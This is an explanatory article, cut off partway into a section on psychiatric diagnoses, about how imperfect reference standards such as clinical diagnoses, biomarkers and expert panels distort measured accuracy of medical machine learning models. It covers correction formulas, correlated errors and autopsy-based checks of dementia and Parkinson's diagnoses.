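# Choosing a reference standard for machine learning predictions when the truth cannot be observed directly

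## What is a model tested against when the truth cannot be observed?

Evaluators measure a machine learning model's accuracy by comparing its predictions with a set of answers that count as correct. For some tasks these answers are easy to get. Anyone can check a rain forecast against a rain gauge the next day, for example. In much of medicine nobody can observe the answer directly, so evaluators score the model against a substitute, such as a doctor's diagnosis or a laboratory test. The score then depends on the substitute as well as on the model. Researchers who evaluate medical tests faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did, so most of the methods for dealing with it, and the best evidence, are clinical.

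Alzheimer's disease, for example, is marked by plaques of the protein amyloid-β and tangles of the protein tau. A pathologist can examine these in brain tissue after death, but while the patient is alive, doctors infer them from symptoms, memory tests, scans and spinal fluid. Wang (2025), in *Detecting Pathology‐Confirmed Neurodegenerative Patterns in Mixed‐Dementia*, calls the examination of brain tissue the diagnostic gold standard for dementia, but notes that most deep learning models have been trained on clinical diagnoses.

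*Multi-modal deep learning and explainable AI for predicting multiple dementia-related neuropathologies* (Chattopadhyay, Kush and colleagues, 2026) tested its model against autopsies. The study used 950 people who had an MRI scan while alive and an autopsy after death. Their records came from the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center, which pools data from more than 40 American research centres. The main network used the scan, age, sex, clinical diagnosis and genetic risk to predict which of six kinds of damage the pathologist would later find. For amyloid, its balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of positive and negative cases it classified correctly) was between 0.74 and 0.85 across four versions, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

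Even an autopsy is an imperfect reference standard, because it shows the brain at death, whereas the prediction concerns the brain at the time of the scan. In the test group, the interval between the two ranged from about five weeks to 15 years, with a median of 4.3 years, and plaques can form in that time. Chattopadhyay and colleagues split the test group at the median interval and found almost the same balanced accuracy for amyloid in both halves, 0.80 and 0.81. This is somewhat reassuring, but with 55 people in one half and 54 in the other, the comparison could easily miss a moderate difference. A greater concern is that the network also received the interval between scan and death as an input, which nobody knows for a patient who is still alive.

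Autopsies are also scarce. Xue, Kowshik and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data*, used clinical diagnoses instead and drew 45,349 people from the same database, nearly fifty times as many as were in the autopsy study.

The *target condition* is the state of the world that a prediction is about, whether or not anyone can observe it. In this example, it is Alzheimer's pathology in the brain on the day of the scan. The *reference standard* is the procedure whose result evaluators treat as the right answer when they score the model, which here is the autopsy. A *proxy* is a reference standard that evaluators know to differ from the target condition in at least some cases. An autopsy fifteen years after the scan is therefore a proxy, though a good one.

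### How the scores work

Suppose that 1,000 patients attend a memory clinic and a model flags 460 of them as having Alzheimer's disease. The figures in this example are invented, and for now the reference standard is always correct.

| | Reference positive | Reference negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model positive | 340 | 120 | 460 |
| Model negative | 60 | 480 | 540 |
| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

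*Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition who test positive, here 340 of 400, or 85%. *Specificity* is the share of people without it who test negative, here 480 of 600, or 80%. Both are calculated from the columns. A doctor interpreting a test result needs the predictive values, which are calculated from the rows. The *positive predictive value* is the share of positive results that are right (340 of 460, or 74%), and the *negative predictive value* is the share of negative results that are right (480 of 540, or 89%).

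Predictive values depend heavily on how common the condition is. If p is the proportion of patients who have it, then

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)).

At the clinic, the prevalence p is 0.4. In a population where p is 0.1, the same model with the same sensitivity and specificity has a positive predictive value of only 32%, because the false alarms come from a larger healthy group. Sensitivity and specificity vary less, but Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues (2015) warn in *STARD 2015*, a reporting standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy, that both still change with how patients present, which tests they have already had, and how the reference standard is defined.

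The mix of patients also explains why Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported balanced accuracy rather than the percentage of correct answers. In one subset of their data, 439 of 513 people had amyloid pathology. A program that called everybody in that subset positive would have been right 86% of the time but had a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

Most models produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as positive. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate, which is 1 minus specificity, at every possible threshold. The *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half.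 An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking.

Because the AUC does not depend on how common a condition is, it can make a model look better than it would perform in practice. Xue and colleagues report an AUC of 0.96 for distinguishing ten causes of dementia when all predictions are pooled, and 0.91 when each cause counts equally. The area under the curve of positive predictive value against sensitivity, also with each cause counted equally, was 0.36 because several of the causes are rare.

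All of these numbers come from a table whose columns show each patient's result on the reference standard, not whether the patient has the disease. If the reference standard misclassifies 40 of the 1,000 patients, those 40 are counted in the wrong column, and the percentages can rise or fall, depending partly on whether the model misclassifies the same patients. A reader could not detect the error from the table alone.

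### "Ground truth" and "gold standard"

The older names for a reference standard hide this possibility. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, trace "ground truth" to meteorology, where it means information gathered on the ground instead of by remote sensing. Specialists in satellite imaging were using the phrase by 1972, and it suits their work because someone can walk into a field and see what is growing there. Machine learning researchers adopted the phrase for the labels in a dataset, which in medical imaging are typically annotations by human experts. "Gold standard" comes from monetary policy, where it meant fixing a currency's value to an amount of gold, and entered medical research in 1979.

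CLAIM, a checklist for reporting imaging studies, recommends in its 2024 revision that authors use "reference standard" instead of "ground truth" or "gold standard". The revision followed two rounds of surveys of a panel of physicians, AI scientists, editors and statisticians. Tejani and colleagues argue that "ground truth" implies knowledge of the absolute truth when a biomedical label may be uncertain, and that even in economics a gold standard is no longer fixed. "Reference standard" also matches the language of STARD. The review *Deep learning for cardiac CT segmentation for congenital heart disease* still equates ground truth with the gold standard, and reports that five of the studies it covers did not disclose where their labels came from.

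Some ambiguity remains after the change of name, because sources define a gold standard differently. For Bossuyt and colleagues, a reference standard is the best available method for establishing whether the target condition is present, and a gold standard would be a reference standard free of error. Chen, Mermel and Liu (2021), in *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*, define a reference standard the same way but describe a gold standard as one that is widely agreed upon. The two definitions of a gold standard differ in the cases that matter here, where a method can be widely agreed upon and still make errors. Where no gold standard exists, Chen and colleagues accept a proxy that correlates highly with the clinical outcome. For a comparison with anything weaker, they want authors to report *agreement* with the comparative method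 instead of using the terms accuracy, sensitivity and specificity.

This rule is sensible because observing that a model agreed with a particular radiologist in 90% of cases is not enough to call it 90% accurate, which requires an inference about the patients. But under the rule, professional opinion and practice determine what qualifies as a reference standard, so it offers little protection when the whole profession shares a mistake.

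Industrial measurement has a stricter vocabulary. A standard of the International Organization for Standardization, ISO 5725, defines *trueness* as the closeness between the expected result of a measurement and the true value, which makes it a matter of systematic error and leaves random scatter aside. Since the true value is rarely available, an "accepted reference value" takes its place. It can be:

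- a value that rests on scientific principles;
- a value that a national or international organisation has certified by experiment;
- a consensus value from collaborative work under a scientific or engineering group;
- failing all of these, the mean of a specified population of measurements.

*How Trueness of Clinical Decision Support Systems Based on Machine Learning Is Assessed?* (Poiron, Cabon and Cuggia, 2024) applied this scheme to 77 papers from 2022, selected at random from 265 while preserving the mix of data types. It placed 33 in the first category and 12 in the third. The remaining 32, or about two in five, fitted none of the categories. Of these, 15 did not directly state how they defined the truth, nine used different experts for separate batches of cases, and five relied on a single annotator.

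The references used in the 33 papers in the first category may be less reliable than the category's name implies. Poiron and colleagues say in their discussion that the conforming references came from either documented clinical practice or expert consensus. A diagnosis in a patient's file can apparently count as an established value, even though the file only shows what a doctor concluded.

### Three properties of a reference

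Whether a reference standard is adequate depends on its independence, accuracy and construct validity, and it can be strong on one of these and weak on another.

A reference is *independent* if the people who determined it used neither the model's output nor its input data. Under STARD, studies should report whether the assessors of the reference standard had access to clinical information and to the results of the test under evaluation. Sharing input data can compromise independence as much as seeing the model's output. The model of Xue and colleagues used cognitive tests, functional assessments and MRI scans, and memory tests were among its most influential inputs. Clinicians who diagnose dementia rely on the same kinds of evidence. Close agreement between the model and clinicians therefore partly reflects a shared way of interpreting memory tests, and would persist even if those tests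 were misleading.

The *accuracy* of a reference is how often it agrees with the target condition. Evaluators can measure this only if they have a better reference for at least some patients, such as the minority who are autopsied. Otherwise, they must estimate it or argue for it.

A reference has *construct validity* if it measures what the claim is about. Suppose a model is claimed to detect Alzheimer's disease from scans, and an evaluator tests this by checking which patients died within five years. This is a poor test of the claim because people die of many other causes and many patients with Alzheimer's disease live longer than that. The problem remains even though the reference is independent, since the registrar of deaths never saw the scans, and death records are rarely wrong about whether someone has died.

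Poor construct validity usually lowers accuracy too, but the loss is not always visible. If doctors at a hospital prescribed a drug to nearly every patient with Alzheimer's disease and to hardly anyone else, the prescription records would closely match who has the disease. The records would still measure a prescribing decision, though, and the match would disappear if the hospital changed its prescribing policy.

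Whether expert readings of X-rays are a good reference depends on the claim being tested. In *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021) had six radiologists review each of 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings, including nodules and fractures. Such readings are an adequate reference for the claim that a model finds the nodules *visible on this X-ray*. Because that claim is about the image, the radiologists have to look at the same image as the model, and independence requires only that they do not see the model's answer. The same readings are a poor reference for the claim that the model detects *lung disease*, because neither the radiologists nor the model can see a tumour hidden behind the heart, and the evaluation would count the model's miss as a correct negative.

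### Four families of proxy

The proxies in common use fall into four families.

A model can be tested against a **diagnosis**, the conclusion a clinician reached about the patient, usually during ordinary care or a research visit. Databases hold many diagnoses, which is how Xue and colleagues could assemble 51,269 participants from nine cohorts.

**Later outcome.** The reference is what happens to the patient after the prediction, for example whether mild memory trouble turns into dementia. The evaluator has to decide in advance how long to wait for it.

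The reference can be a **biomarker**, a physical measurement that tracks the disease, such as a positron emission tomography (PET) scan that shows amyloid in the living brain. Someone must choose the cut-off that turns the measurement into a yes or no. For one cohort, Xue and colleagues set it at 20 on the centiloid scale, a common scale for amyloid scans.

In an **expert panel**, several specialists judge the same case, separately or in discussion, and a rule combines their judgements into one label. Duggan and colleagues compared individual readers, a majority vote and a panel discussion on the same X-rays.

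A model can be tested against several reference standards, and the results may support different claims. The AUC of 0.96 that Xue and colleagues report measures how well their model reproduces clinicians' diagnoses, which, as they acknowledge, vary with subjective interpretation and the information available. They also compared the model's output with PET scans and autopsies. The model gave higher probabilities of Alzheimer's disease to people with amyloid on PET than to people without it, among 440 participants in one cohort and 1,108 in another. Its probabilities were also higher when autopsies found more severe plaques and tangles. These comparisons bring the evidence closer to the disease itself, but they establish an association and do not measure how many patients the model would misclassify.

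## How do errors in the reference change a model's measured accuracy?

The effect of reference errors on a model's score is easiest to calculate under *conditional independence*, which means that among patients with the same true state, the model's errors are unrelated to the reference's errors. Among people with the disease, the model is then equally likely to miss a case whether or not the reference misses it. The same is true of false alarms among people without the disease.

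Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a disease, and that the reference has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The reference labels 90 of the 100 patients with the disease and 45 of the 900 without it as positive, for a total of 135. A perfect model flags only the 90 of these who have the disease, so its measured sensitivity is 90/135, or 0.667. The reference labels the other 865 patients negative, including 10 who have the disease. The model flags those 10 too, and they count as false positives, so its measured specificity is 855/865, or 0.988.

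Statisticians call these figures the *apparent* sensitivity and specificity. Let p be the prevalence, Se and Sp the model's true sensitivity and specificity, and SeR and SpR those of the reference. Under conditional independence,

apparent sensitivity = [p·Se·SeR + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)(1 − SpR)] / [p·SeR + (1 − p)(1 − SpR)]

apparent specificity = [(1 − p)·Sp·SpR + p(1 − Se)(1 − SeR)] / [(1 − p)·SpR + p(1 − SeR)].

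Sherwin (2022) derives the same formulas from patient counts in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*. The first formula divides the share of patients whom both the model and the reference label positive by the share whom the reference labels positive. The model and the reference both label a patient positive when both are right about a sick patient or both are wrong about a healthy one.

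Apparent sensitivity is therefore a weighted average of the model's true sensitivity and its false positive rate, with the reference's positive predictive value as the weight on true sensitivity. A model that does better than chance has a false positive rate below its true sensitivity, so independent errors can lower its apparent sensitivity but not raise it. The table applies the formulas to three models and adds a fourth that copies the reference.

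| Model | True sensitivity | True specificity | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.667 | 0.988 |
| Moderately accurate | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.633 | 0.792 |
| Flags too many patients | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.733 | 0.594 |
| Copies the reference, errors included | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model that flags too many patients has a higher apparent sensitivity than the perfect model because it also flags many of the 45 healthy people whom the reference mislabels, but its poor specificity reveals the problem. The copy scores higher than the perfect model on both measures, so nothing in its scores shows that it misses a tenth of the patients with the disease. The formulas do not apply to the copy because its errors coincide exactly with those of the reference. An evaluator who ranked these models by their scores would put the copy first, and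 training a model on labels from the same procedure tends to make it such a copy.

Comparisons between models are usually fairly robust to errors in the reference. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference usually caused only limited bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities. The bias became strong when one test's errors were closely correlated with those of the reference and the other's were not. That could easily happen if evaluators used radiologists as the reference to compare a blood test with a model trained on radiologists' readings.

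The effect on measured accuracy depends on the kind of error the reference makes. If the reference misses patients but never gives a false positive, then under conditional independence the model's measured sensitivity is unchanged and its measured specificity is lower. Lim, Wannapinij and colleagues (2013), in *Using a Web-Based Application to Define the Accuracy of Diagnostic Tests*, describe a case from Thailand, where researchers tested 320 patients for melioidosis, a bacterial infection. An antibody test had a specificity of only 73% when judged against bacterial culture, and researchers had discarded it. A latent class analysis, which treats the true state as unobserved, later estimated the sensitivity of culture at about 62% and the specificity of the antibody test at about 95%. If those estimates are right, many of the antibody test's apparent false positives were infections that culture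 had missed.

### Rare conditions and labels from language models

When the reference is imperfect, even measured sensitivity and specificity depend on prevalence. If half of the patients in the example had the disease instead of a tenth, the perfect model's apparent sensitivity would rise from 0.667 to 0.947, and its apparent specificity would fall from 0.988 to 0.905. Two hospitals using the same model and reference could therefore report very different sensitivities only because a larger share of patients at one of them have the disease.

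Radiologists write their findings as free text, so evaluators who want labels for many thousands of scans increasingly use a large language model to extract them from the reports. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated how errors in such labels affect the evaluation of an imaging model. They created 10,000 artificial cases at prevalences of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90%, and varied the labels' sensitivity and specificity from 90% to 100% in steps of one percentage point. For each combination, they calculated the best and worst scores the imaging model could receive and ran 5,000 random trials.

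At a prevalence of 10%, lowering the specificity of the labels from 100% to 90% reduced a perfect model's apparent sensitivity from 100% to about 53%, while its apparent specificity stayed above 98%. The abstract gives 53% for a label specificity of 95%, but this appears to be a mistake, because the formula gives 69% there and 53% at 90%. At a prevalence of 90% the pattern reversed, and labels with a sensitivity of 90% reduced a perfect model's apparent specificity to about 53%. At a prevalence of 10%, an imaging model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95% had an apparent sensitivity below its true value whenever the specificity of the labels was below 95%, even with the best possible overlap between model and labels.

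Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that developers should write their prompts to favour specificity when the finding is rare and sensitivity when it is common. This advice is sound but may not be enough for very rare findings. If 1% of scans show a finding and the labels have 98% sensitivity and 98% specificity, a perfect model would have an apparent sensitivity of only 33% by the formula.

In the random trials, the imaging model's errors were also unrelated to the language model's, so measured scores had to fall. In practice, developers may have trained the imaging model on labels extracted from similar reports by similar software. If a language model regularly labels "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia, an imaging model trained on its labels may learn to flag the same ambiguous scans, and its score could then be too high. The simulation also covers only errors in extracting labels from reports,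 and a language model that extracts every finding correctly will still reproduce the radiologist's errors.

### The area under the curve, and why more data does not help

Label errors also affect the AUC. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, prove a simple formula for it. Let α be the share of reference-positive patients who are in fact healthy, and β the share of reference-negative patients who in fact have the disease. Then

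apparent AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β)/2.

In the example, α is 45/135, or 0.333, and β is 10/865, or 0.012, so a true AUC of 0.95 is measured as 0.795. The AUC compares pairs of one positive and one negative patient. When the reference supplies the labels, about 34% of these pairs contain two sick patients or two healthy ones. The model can do no better than chance on those pairs, so they pull the measured AUC towards 0.5.

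Even a perfect ranking would score only 0.83 against this reference. If a model scores higher than that, say 0.92, it probably shares some of the reference's errors, unless the estimated error rates are wrong or the sample is small and unusual.

Because the formula is linear, a model with a higher true AUC also has a higher apparent AUC. Menon and colleagues prove the same for balanced error, which is 1 minus balanced accuracy, and show that no other weighted sum of the false positive and false negative rates has such a linear relationship in general. An evaluator can therefore use either AUC or balanced error to rank two models without knowing the reference's error rates. However, this requires that the chance of a wrong label depend only on the patient's true state. Medical labels often don't meet this condition, because a small or blurred tumour is harder to detect than a large one for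 both the radiologist and the model.

A larger sample does not remove the bias. With 1,000 patients, the 95% confidence interval for the perfect model's sensitivity runs from about 0.59 to 0.75. With 100,000, it runs from about 0.66 to 0.67, although the true value is 1. The interval reflects how much the result would vary with a different sample of patients, but the same labeling procedure would make the same kinds of mistake on any sample. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reports the same problem in simulations with sample sizes from 50 to 1,000. In all three main scenarios, the uncorrected sensitivity remained more than 0.1 below the truth at every sample size. A large dataset with a poor reference can be more misleading than a small one, because the narrow interval makes the biased estimate look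 more certain.

### When the model and the reference make the same mistakes

Conditional independence is often implausible in medicine, and the scores can change a great deal without it. Take the moderately accurate model from the table, which flags 85 of the 100 patients with the disease and 180 of the 900 without it. If its errors are independent of the reference's errors, it flags about 86 of the 135 reference-positive patients. That number falls to 75 if the errors overlap as little as possible and rises to 130 if they overlap as much as possible. The model's apparent sensitivity could therefore range from 0.56 to 0.96. It exceeds the true value of 0.85 once the model and the reference share about 30 more positives than they would if their errors were independent.

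*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) works through a similar example with 1,000 cases, of which 100 are truly positive. The classifier has a true sensitivity and specificity of 0.80, and the reference has 0.90 for both. The reference labels 180 cases positive. If the errors are independent, the classifier also labels 90 of these positive, giving an apparent sensitivity of 0.50. If the classifier makes every error that the reference makes, it labels 170 of them positive, giving an apparent sensitivity of 0.94. Foody also tested a classifier no better than a coin toss against a reference that was wrong in 30% of cases, again with every reference error shared. The classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient reached 0.65, on a measure where a coin toss should score 0 and a perfect classifier 1.

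Evaluators cannot tell from the results how much the reference's errors overlap with the model's. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (Obradović, 2022) points out that the relevant correlation is the one among patients with the same true state, and that nobody observes the true state. Evaluators therefore have to judge from how the reference was produced whether its errors are likely to match the model's.

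**Plain reference error** is unrelated to the model, as when a laboratory mixes up samples or a clerk enters the wrong code. Such errors lower both measured sensitivity and measured specificity, as in the formulas above.

**Incorporation bias** arises when the result under test helps to determine the reference. It raises measured sensitivity and specificity. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman (2013), in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, give the example of a study that measured how well the blood protein troponin T predicted major cardiac events. Those events included heart attacks, which the study defined by a raised troponin T. The bias can also enter more subtly, when people who know the test result look harder for evidence that supports it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a comparison of ultrasound with venography, an X-ray examination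 of the veins, that gave no indication that the people reading the venograms were unaware of the ultrasound results. A model's output causes the same bias if a radiologist sees it while labelling the scan.

**Correlated errors from a shared source** can occur even if nobody who sets the reference sees the model's output. For example, the radiologists and the model may both miss a tumour hidden behind the heart. Kohn and colleagues find that correlated errors raise both scores, although a slight correlation may only partly offset the fall that independent errors would cause.

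Incorporation and a shared source are easy to confuse when the test is a machine learning model. Kohn and colleagues discuss a study of acute heart failure in which two cardiologists made the reference diagnosis after reviewing each patient's records, including the chest X-ray. An enlarged heart on the X-ray was the best clinical predictor of heart failure. This result is subject to incorporation bias, because the cardiologists had used the X-ray to make the diagnosis. Suppose instead that evaluators tested a model that reads chest X-rays against the same diagnoses. The cardiologists would have seen the model's input but not its output, so a report could truthfully say they were blinded to the model. But the model's score would still be inflated, because the model and the cardiologists relied on the same X-ray. Hiding the model's output prevents incorporation bias, but removing the shared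 source requires a reference based on different evidence.

Research on dental AI suggests that the choice of reference can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. In *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, Alkhattab and Bokhary (2026) reviewed 44 studies of models that detect inflammation around the tips of tooth roots. In 34, the reference was either a person's reading of the same image the model received or could not be established. Only eight used an independent reference. One commercial product family had a sensitivity of 92.3% against a consensus of people who read the same images, but 47.9% against three-dimensional scans (cone-beam CT) read by people who did not know the model's results.

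Differences between product versions or patients may explain part of this gap, but many lesions also don't show up on ordinary dental X-rays. In 888 examinations covered by the review, close-up X-rays of individual teeth showed 55% of the lesions visible on cone-beam CT. A model that found 92.3% of the lesions a human could see on such X-rays, and no others, would find about 51% of those visible on CT. The drop is therefore roughly what we would expect if the model reads X-rays nearly as well as people do and misses the lesions they miss.

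### Correcting the scores

If evaluators know the sensitivity and specificity of the reference, and errors are independent, they can run the formulas backwards. John Gart and Alfred Buck published a method in 1966, and Maurice Staquet and colleagues published another in 1981. The two are algebraically equivalent. In Staquet's version,

corrected sensitivity = (g·SpR − b) / (e − N(1 − SpR))

corrected specificity = (h·SeR − c) / (N·SeR − e),

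where N is the number of patients, e the number the reference labels positive, and g and h the numbers the model labels positive and negative. The disagreements are b, the patients whom only the model labels positive, and c, those whom only the reference labels positive.

Umemneku Chikere and colleagues apply the method to a study of people with HIV, which tested how well cytology (the examination of loose cells under a microscope) detected precancerous changes in the anus. The reference was a punch biopsy, which removes a small sample of tissue. Both tests were positive in 40 patients, only cytology in 22, only the biopsy in 22, and neither in 177. Cytology's uncorrected sensitivity is therefore 40/62, or 0.65. The study assumed that the biopsy had a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.91.

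The correction first estimates how many of the 62 patients with positive cytology truly have the condition by dividing 62 × 0.91 − 22 by 0.65 (SeR + SpR − 1), which gives about 53. A similar calculation gives about 59 patients with the condition in the whole study. The corrected sensitivity is 53/59, or 0.89, and the specificity rises from 0.89 to 0.96.

The large apparent improvement for cytology depends heavily on the assumed accuracy of the biopsy. The corrected sensitivity would be 0.75 if the biopsy's specificity were 0.95 instead of 0.91, and an impossible 1.06 if it were 0.88. The 0.91 came from a study of punch biopsies taken during colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, and may not hold for a different part of the body. The assumption that the two tests err independently is also doubtful, since both could miss a small lesion.

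Umemneku Chikere and colleagues also tested the method in simulations. It recovered the true values well when errors were independent and the reference's accuracy was known, though they recommend more than 200 patients when the model is better than the reference. When prevalence was below 0.1 or above 0.9, the method could produce impossible results, because the denominator of one of the formulas approaches zero. In a dental dataset where the reference found early decay in 92% of teeth, the method estimated the true prevalence at 120% and lowered one device's estimated specificity from 0.81 to 0.04.

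Impossible values can also occur at ordinary prevalences. In one of Sherwin's examples, the estimated prevalence is 55% and his formula gives a corrected specificity of 1.015, although he reports 1.00.

The comparison also included a method attributed to Hermann Brenner, who published on the problem in 1996. This method did worse than no correction, lowering the estimated sensitivity of cytology from 0.65 to 0.50. Sherwin suspects that Brenner's equations, which calculate the apparent scores from the true ones, were misread and used to do the reverse. He appears to be right, because the equations printed in the comparison have the same form as the apparent-accuracy formulas above, but with the observed scores in place of the true ones. They therefore apply the distortion a second time instead of removing it, so the poor results are not evidence against Brenner's work.

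Correlated errors are a more serious problem, and every method in the simulations performed poorly when the correlation was substantial. In Foody's example, the correction recovers the true sensitivity of 0.80 from an apparent 0.50 when the errors are independent. But if the classifier and the reference share just 16 more positives among the 1,000 cases, the apparent sensitivity is 0.59 and the correction raises it to 1.00. The correction assumes that errors have lowered the score, so when they have inflated it, the correction can move it further from the true value.

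Evaluators who cannot justify assuming that the test and the reference err independently can instead calculate a range for the test's true error rate. Obradović did this for a widely used rapid COVID-19 test, which a company study had compared with PCR, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material. The rapid test missed 15.4% of the people who were positive on PCR. Obradović assumed that PCR never gives a false positive but misses 10% of infections. At worst, the rapid test also missed every infection that PCR missed, and its true miss rate was 0.9 × 15.4% + 10%, or 23.9%. At best, the rate was 20%, because too few PCR-negative people tested positive on the rapid test for it to have caught many of the infections that PCR missed. Both figures exceed the reported 15.4%, so if the assumptions about PCR are right, the two tests tended to miss the same people.

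The range was narrow because PCR was assumed to miss few infections. The accuracy of typhoid tests is less certain because blood culture, the usual reference, detects only about half of cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) reports that PCR tests for typhoid had a pooled sensitivity of 96% against blood culture. If culture finds exactly half of the cases and gives no false positives, that figure is consistent with PCR detecting anywhere from 48% to 98% of all cases, depending on how many of the cases missed by culture it detects.

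## How well does a clinician's diagnosis stand in for the truth?

A recorded diagnosis is a judgement based on partial information and a particular definition of the disease. A neurologist may not have the scan that would have changed her mind, and the definition can change. The fifth edition of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM-5, dropped an exclusion for bereavement from its definition of major depression, a change that the psychiatrist Florian Seemüller discusses in *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the manual. The same grieving patient could count as healthy under the old edition and as depressed under the new one. A diagnosis also exists only if someone looked for the disease, so an unexamined patient's record won't show the disease even if he has it.

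Researchers can measure how often clinicians are wrong only where they can compare the diagnoses with a more reliable check, such as an autopsy for dementia or Parkinson's disease.

### Dementia and Parkinson's disease against autopsy

*Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer Disease* (Beach, Monsell and colleagues, 2012) compared diagnoses with autopsy findings for 919 people with dementia who had attended American research centres. Doctors had diagnosed each patient, typically about a year before death, with probable Alzheimer's disease, possible Alzheimer's disease or something else. Pathologists then graded the density of plaques and the spread of tangles. Under the most lenient autopsy definition of the disease, a diagnosis of probable or possible Alzheimer's had a sensitivity of 82.7% and a specificity of 54.5%. Counting only the probable cases as positive lowered the sensitivity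 to 70.9% and raised the specificity to 70.8%.

The figures also depend on how pathologists define the disease. Using slides from the same study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of the Clinical Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* reports that 618 of the patients had Alzheimer's disease under the most lenient definition but only 427 under the strictest. Switching to the strictest definition reduces the specificity of the broader clinical diagnosis to 44.3%, although the brains and the clinical diagnoses are the same. Specificities in 25 earlier studies ranged from 37% to 100%. The clinical criteria had stayed the same since 1984, while pathologists had revised theirs several times.

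These errors would make a good model look much worse than it is. Suppose a model predicted the pathology perfectly under the lenient definition, and evaluators scored it against the diagnoses of probable or possible Alzheimer's. It would agree with 511 of the 648 positive diagnoses and 164 of the 271 negative ones, for an apparent sensitivity of 79% and specificity of 61%. The specificity is so low because 107 of the 271 patients whose doctors had diagnosed another disease did have Alzheimer's pathology. Xue and colleagues took many of the labels for their dementia model from the same network of centres.

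The review *Fluid biomarkers for neurodegenerative diseases* describes a study of 142 patients in which researchers underestimated the accuracy of spinal-fluid tests by 14–17% because they relied on clinical diagnoses instead of autopsies.

Later autopsy studies found similar sensitivities but very different specificities. *Neuropathological diagnoses and clinical correlates in older adults in Brazil* reports a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 47% for Alzheimer's disease among 287 people with dementia, close to the American figures. Vöglein, Arzberger and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy of clinical diagnosis in neurodegenerative diseases*, found a sensitivity of 77.3% and a specificity of 89.5% when they compared 455 autopsies in Munich with diagnoses from ordinary German hospitals. Their study favoured the doctors in two ways. If a patient had received several diagnoses over the years,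 the researchers counted the correct one. Many of the patients without Alzheimer's also had movement disorders such as Huntington's disease, which doctors seldom mistake for it.

Clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease is least reliable early on, when an accurate model would be most useful. In *On gaps of clinical diagnosis of dementia subtypes*, doctors identified 57% of patients with Alzheimer's pathology alone when symptoms were very mild, and 86% once the patients had mild dementia.

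Doctors also miss some diseases because they diagnose a more familiar one instead. *Towards optimizing the diagnosis of Lewy body dementia* covers 8,188 American autopsies, of which 1,020 showed Lewy bodies (clumps of the protein alpha-synuclein) in the cortex. Doctors had diagnosed only 41% of these 1,020 people with Lewy body dementia, and 80% of the rest with Alzheimer's disease alone.

More careful doctors would not remove all of these errors, because the same damage affects different people's thinking differently and many brains contain several kinds of damage at once. *The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative Neuropathology Core* used diagnoses from the end of life for the first 100 people autopsied in a large imaging study, so a long wait between diagnosis and autopsy cannot explain the mismatches it reports.

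Clinical diagnosis of Parkinson's disease had a pooled accuracy of 80.6% against autopsy in a 2016 meta-analysis by Giovanni Rizzo and colleagues, cited in *Neuropathological correlates of parkinsonian disorders in a large Dutch autopsy series*. *Confirming Parkinson Disease Diagnosis* reports that specialists in movement disorders were right in 80% of cases at the first assessment and in 84% after follow-up. It also cites a study in which a third of diagnoses changed within a median of 29 months. The labels in a dataset therefore depend on whether it records the first diagnosis or the latest.

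*Refining the diagnostic accuracy of Parkinsonian disorders using metaphenomic annotation* pooled 125 studies with about 9,200 post-mortem cases and concluded that up to one in five diagnoses is wrong even in expert clinics. Doctors had diagnosed Parkinson's disease in 8.3% of people with progressive supranuclear palsy and 7.2% of people with multiple system atrophy, two rarer disorders with similar symptoms.

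The researchers in the Dutch series reached a higher accuracy, 89.3%, by applying newer criteria to records of the patients' whole illness. They acknowledge that this may overstate what doctors can achieve earlier in the illness. They find some reassurance in another study, where the same criteria were 92.6% accurate when compared with expert diagnosis. But this is weak support, because the accuracy of expert diagnosis is itself in question.

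### Psychiatric diagnoses

An autopsy cannot confirm that a patient was depressed or that an unresponsive patient was conscious. For depression, researchers can only check whether a second clinician who interviews the same patient on another occasion makes the same diagnosis. They usually report the result as *kappa*, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the agreement expected from chance alone and 1 is perfect agreement.

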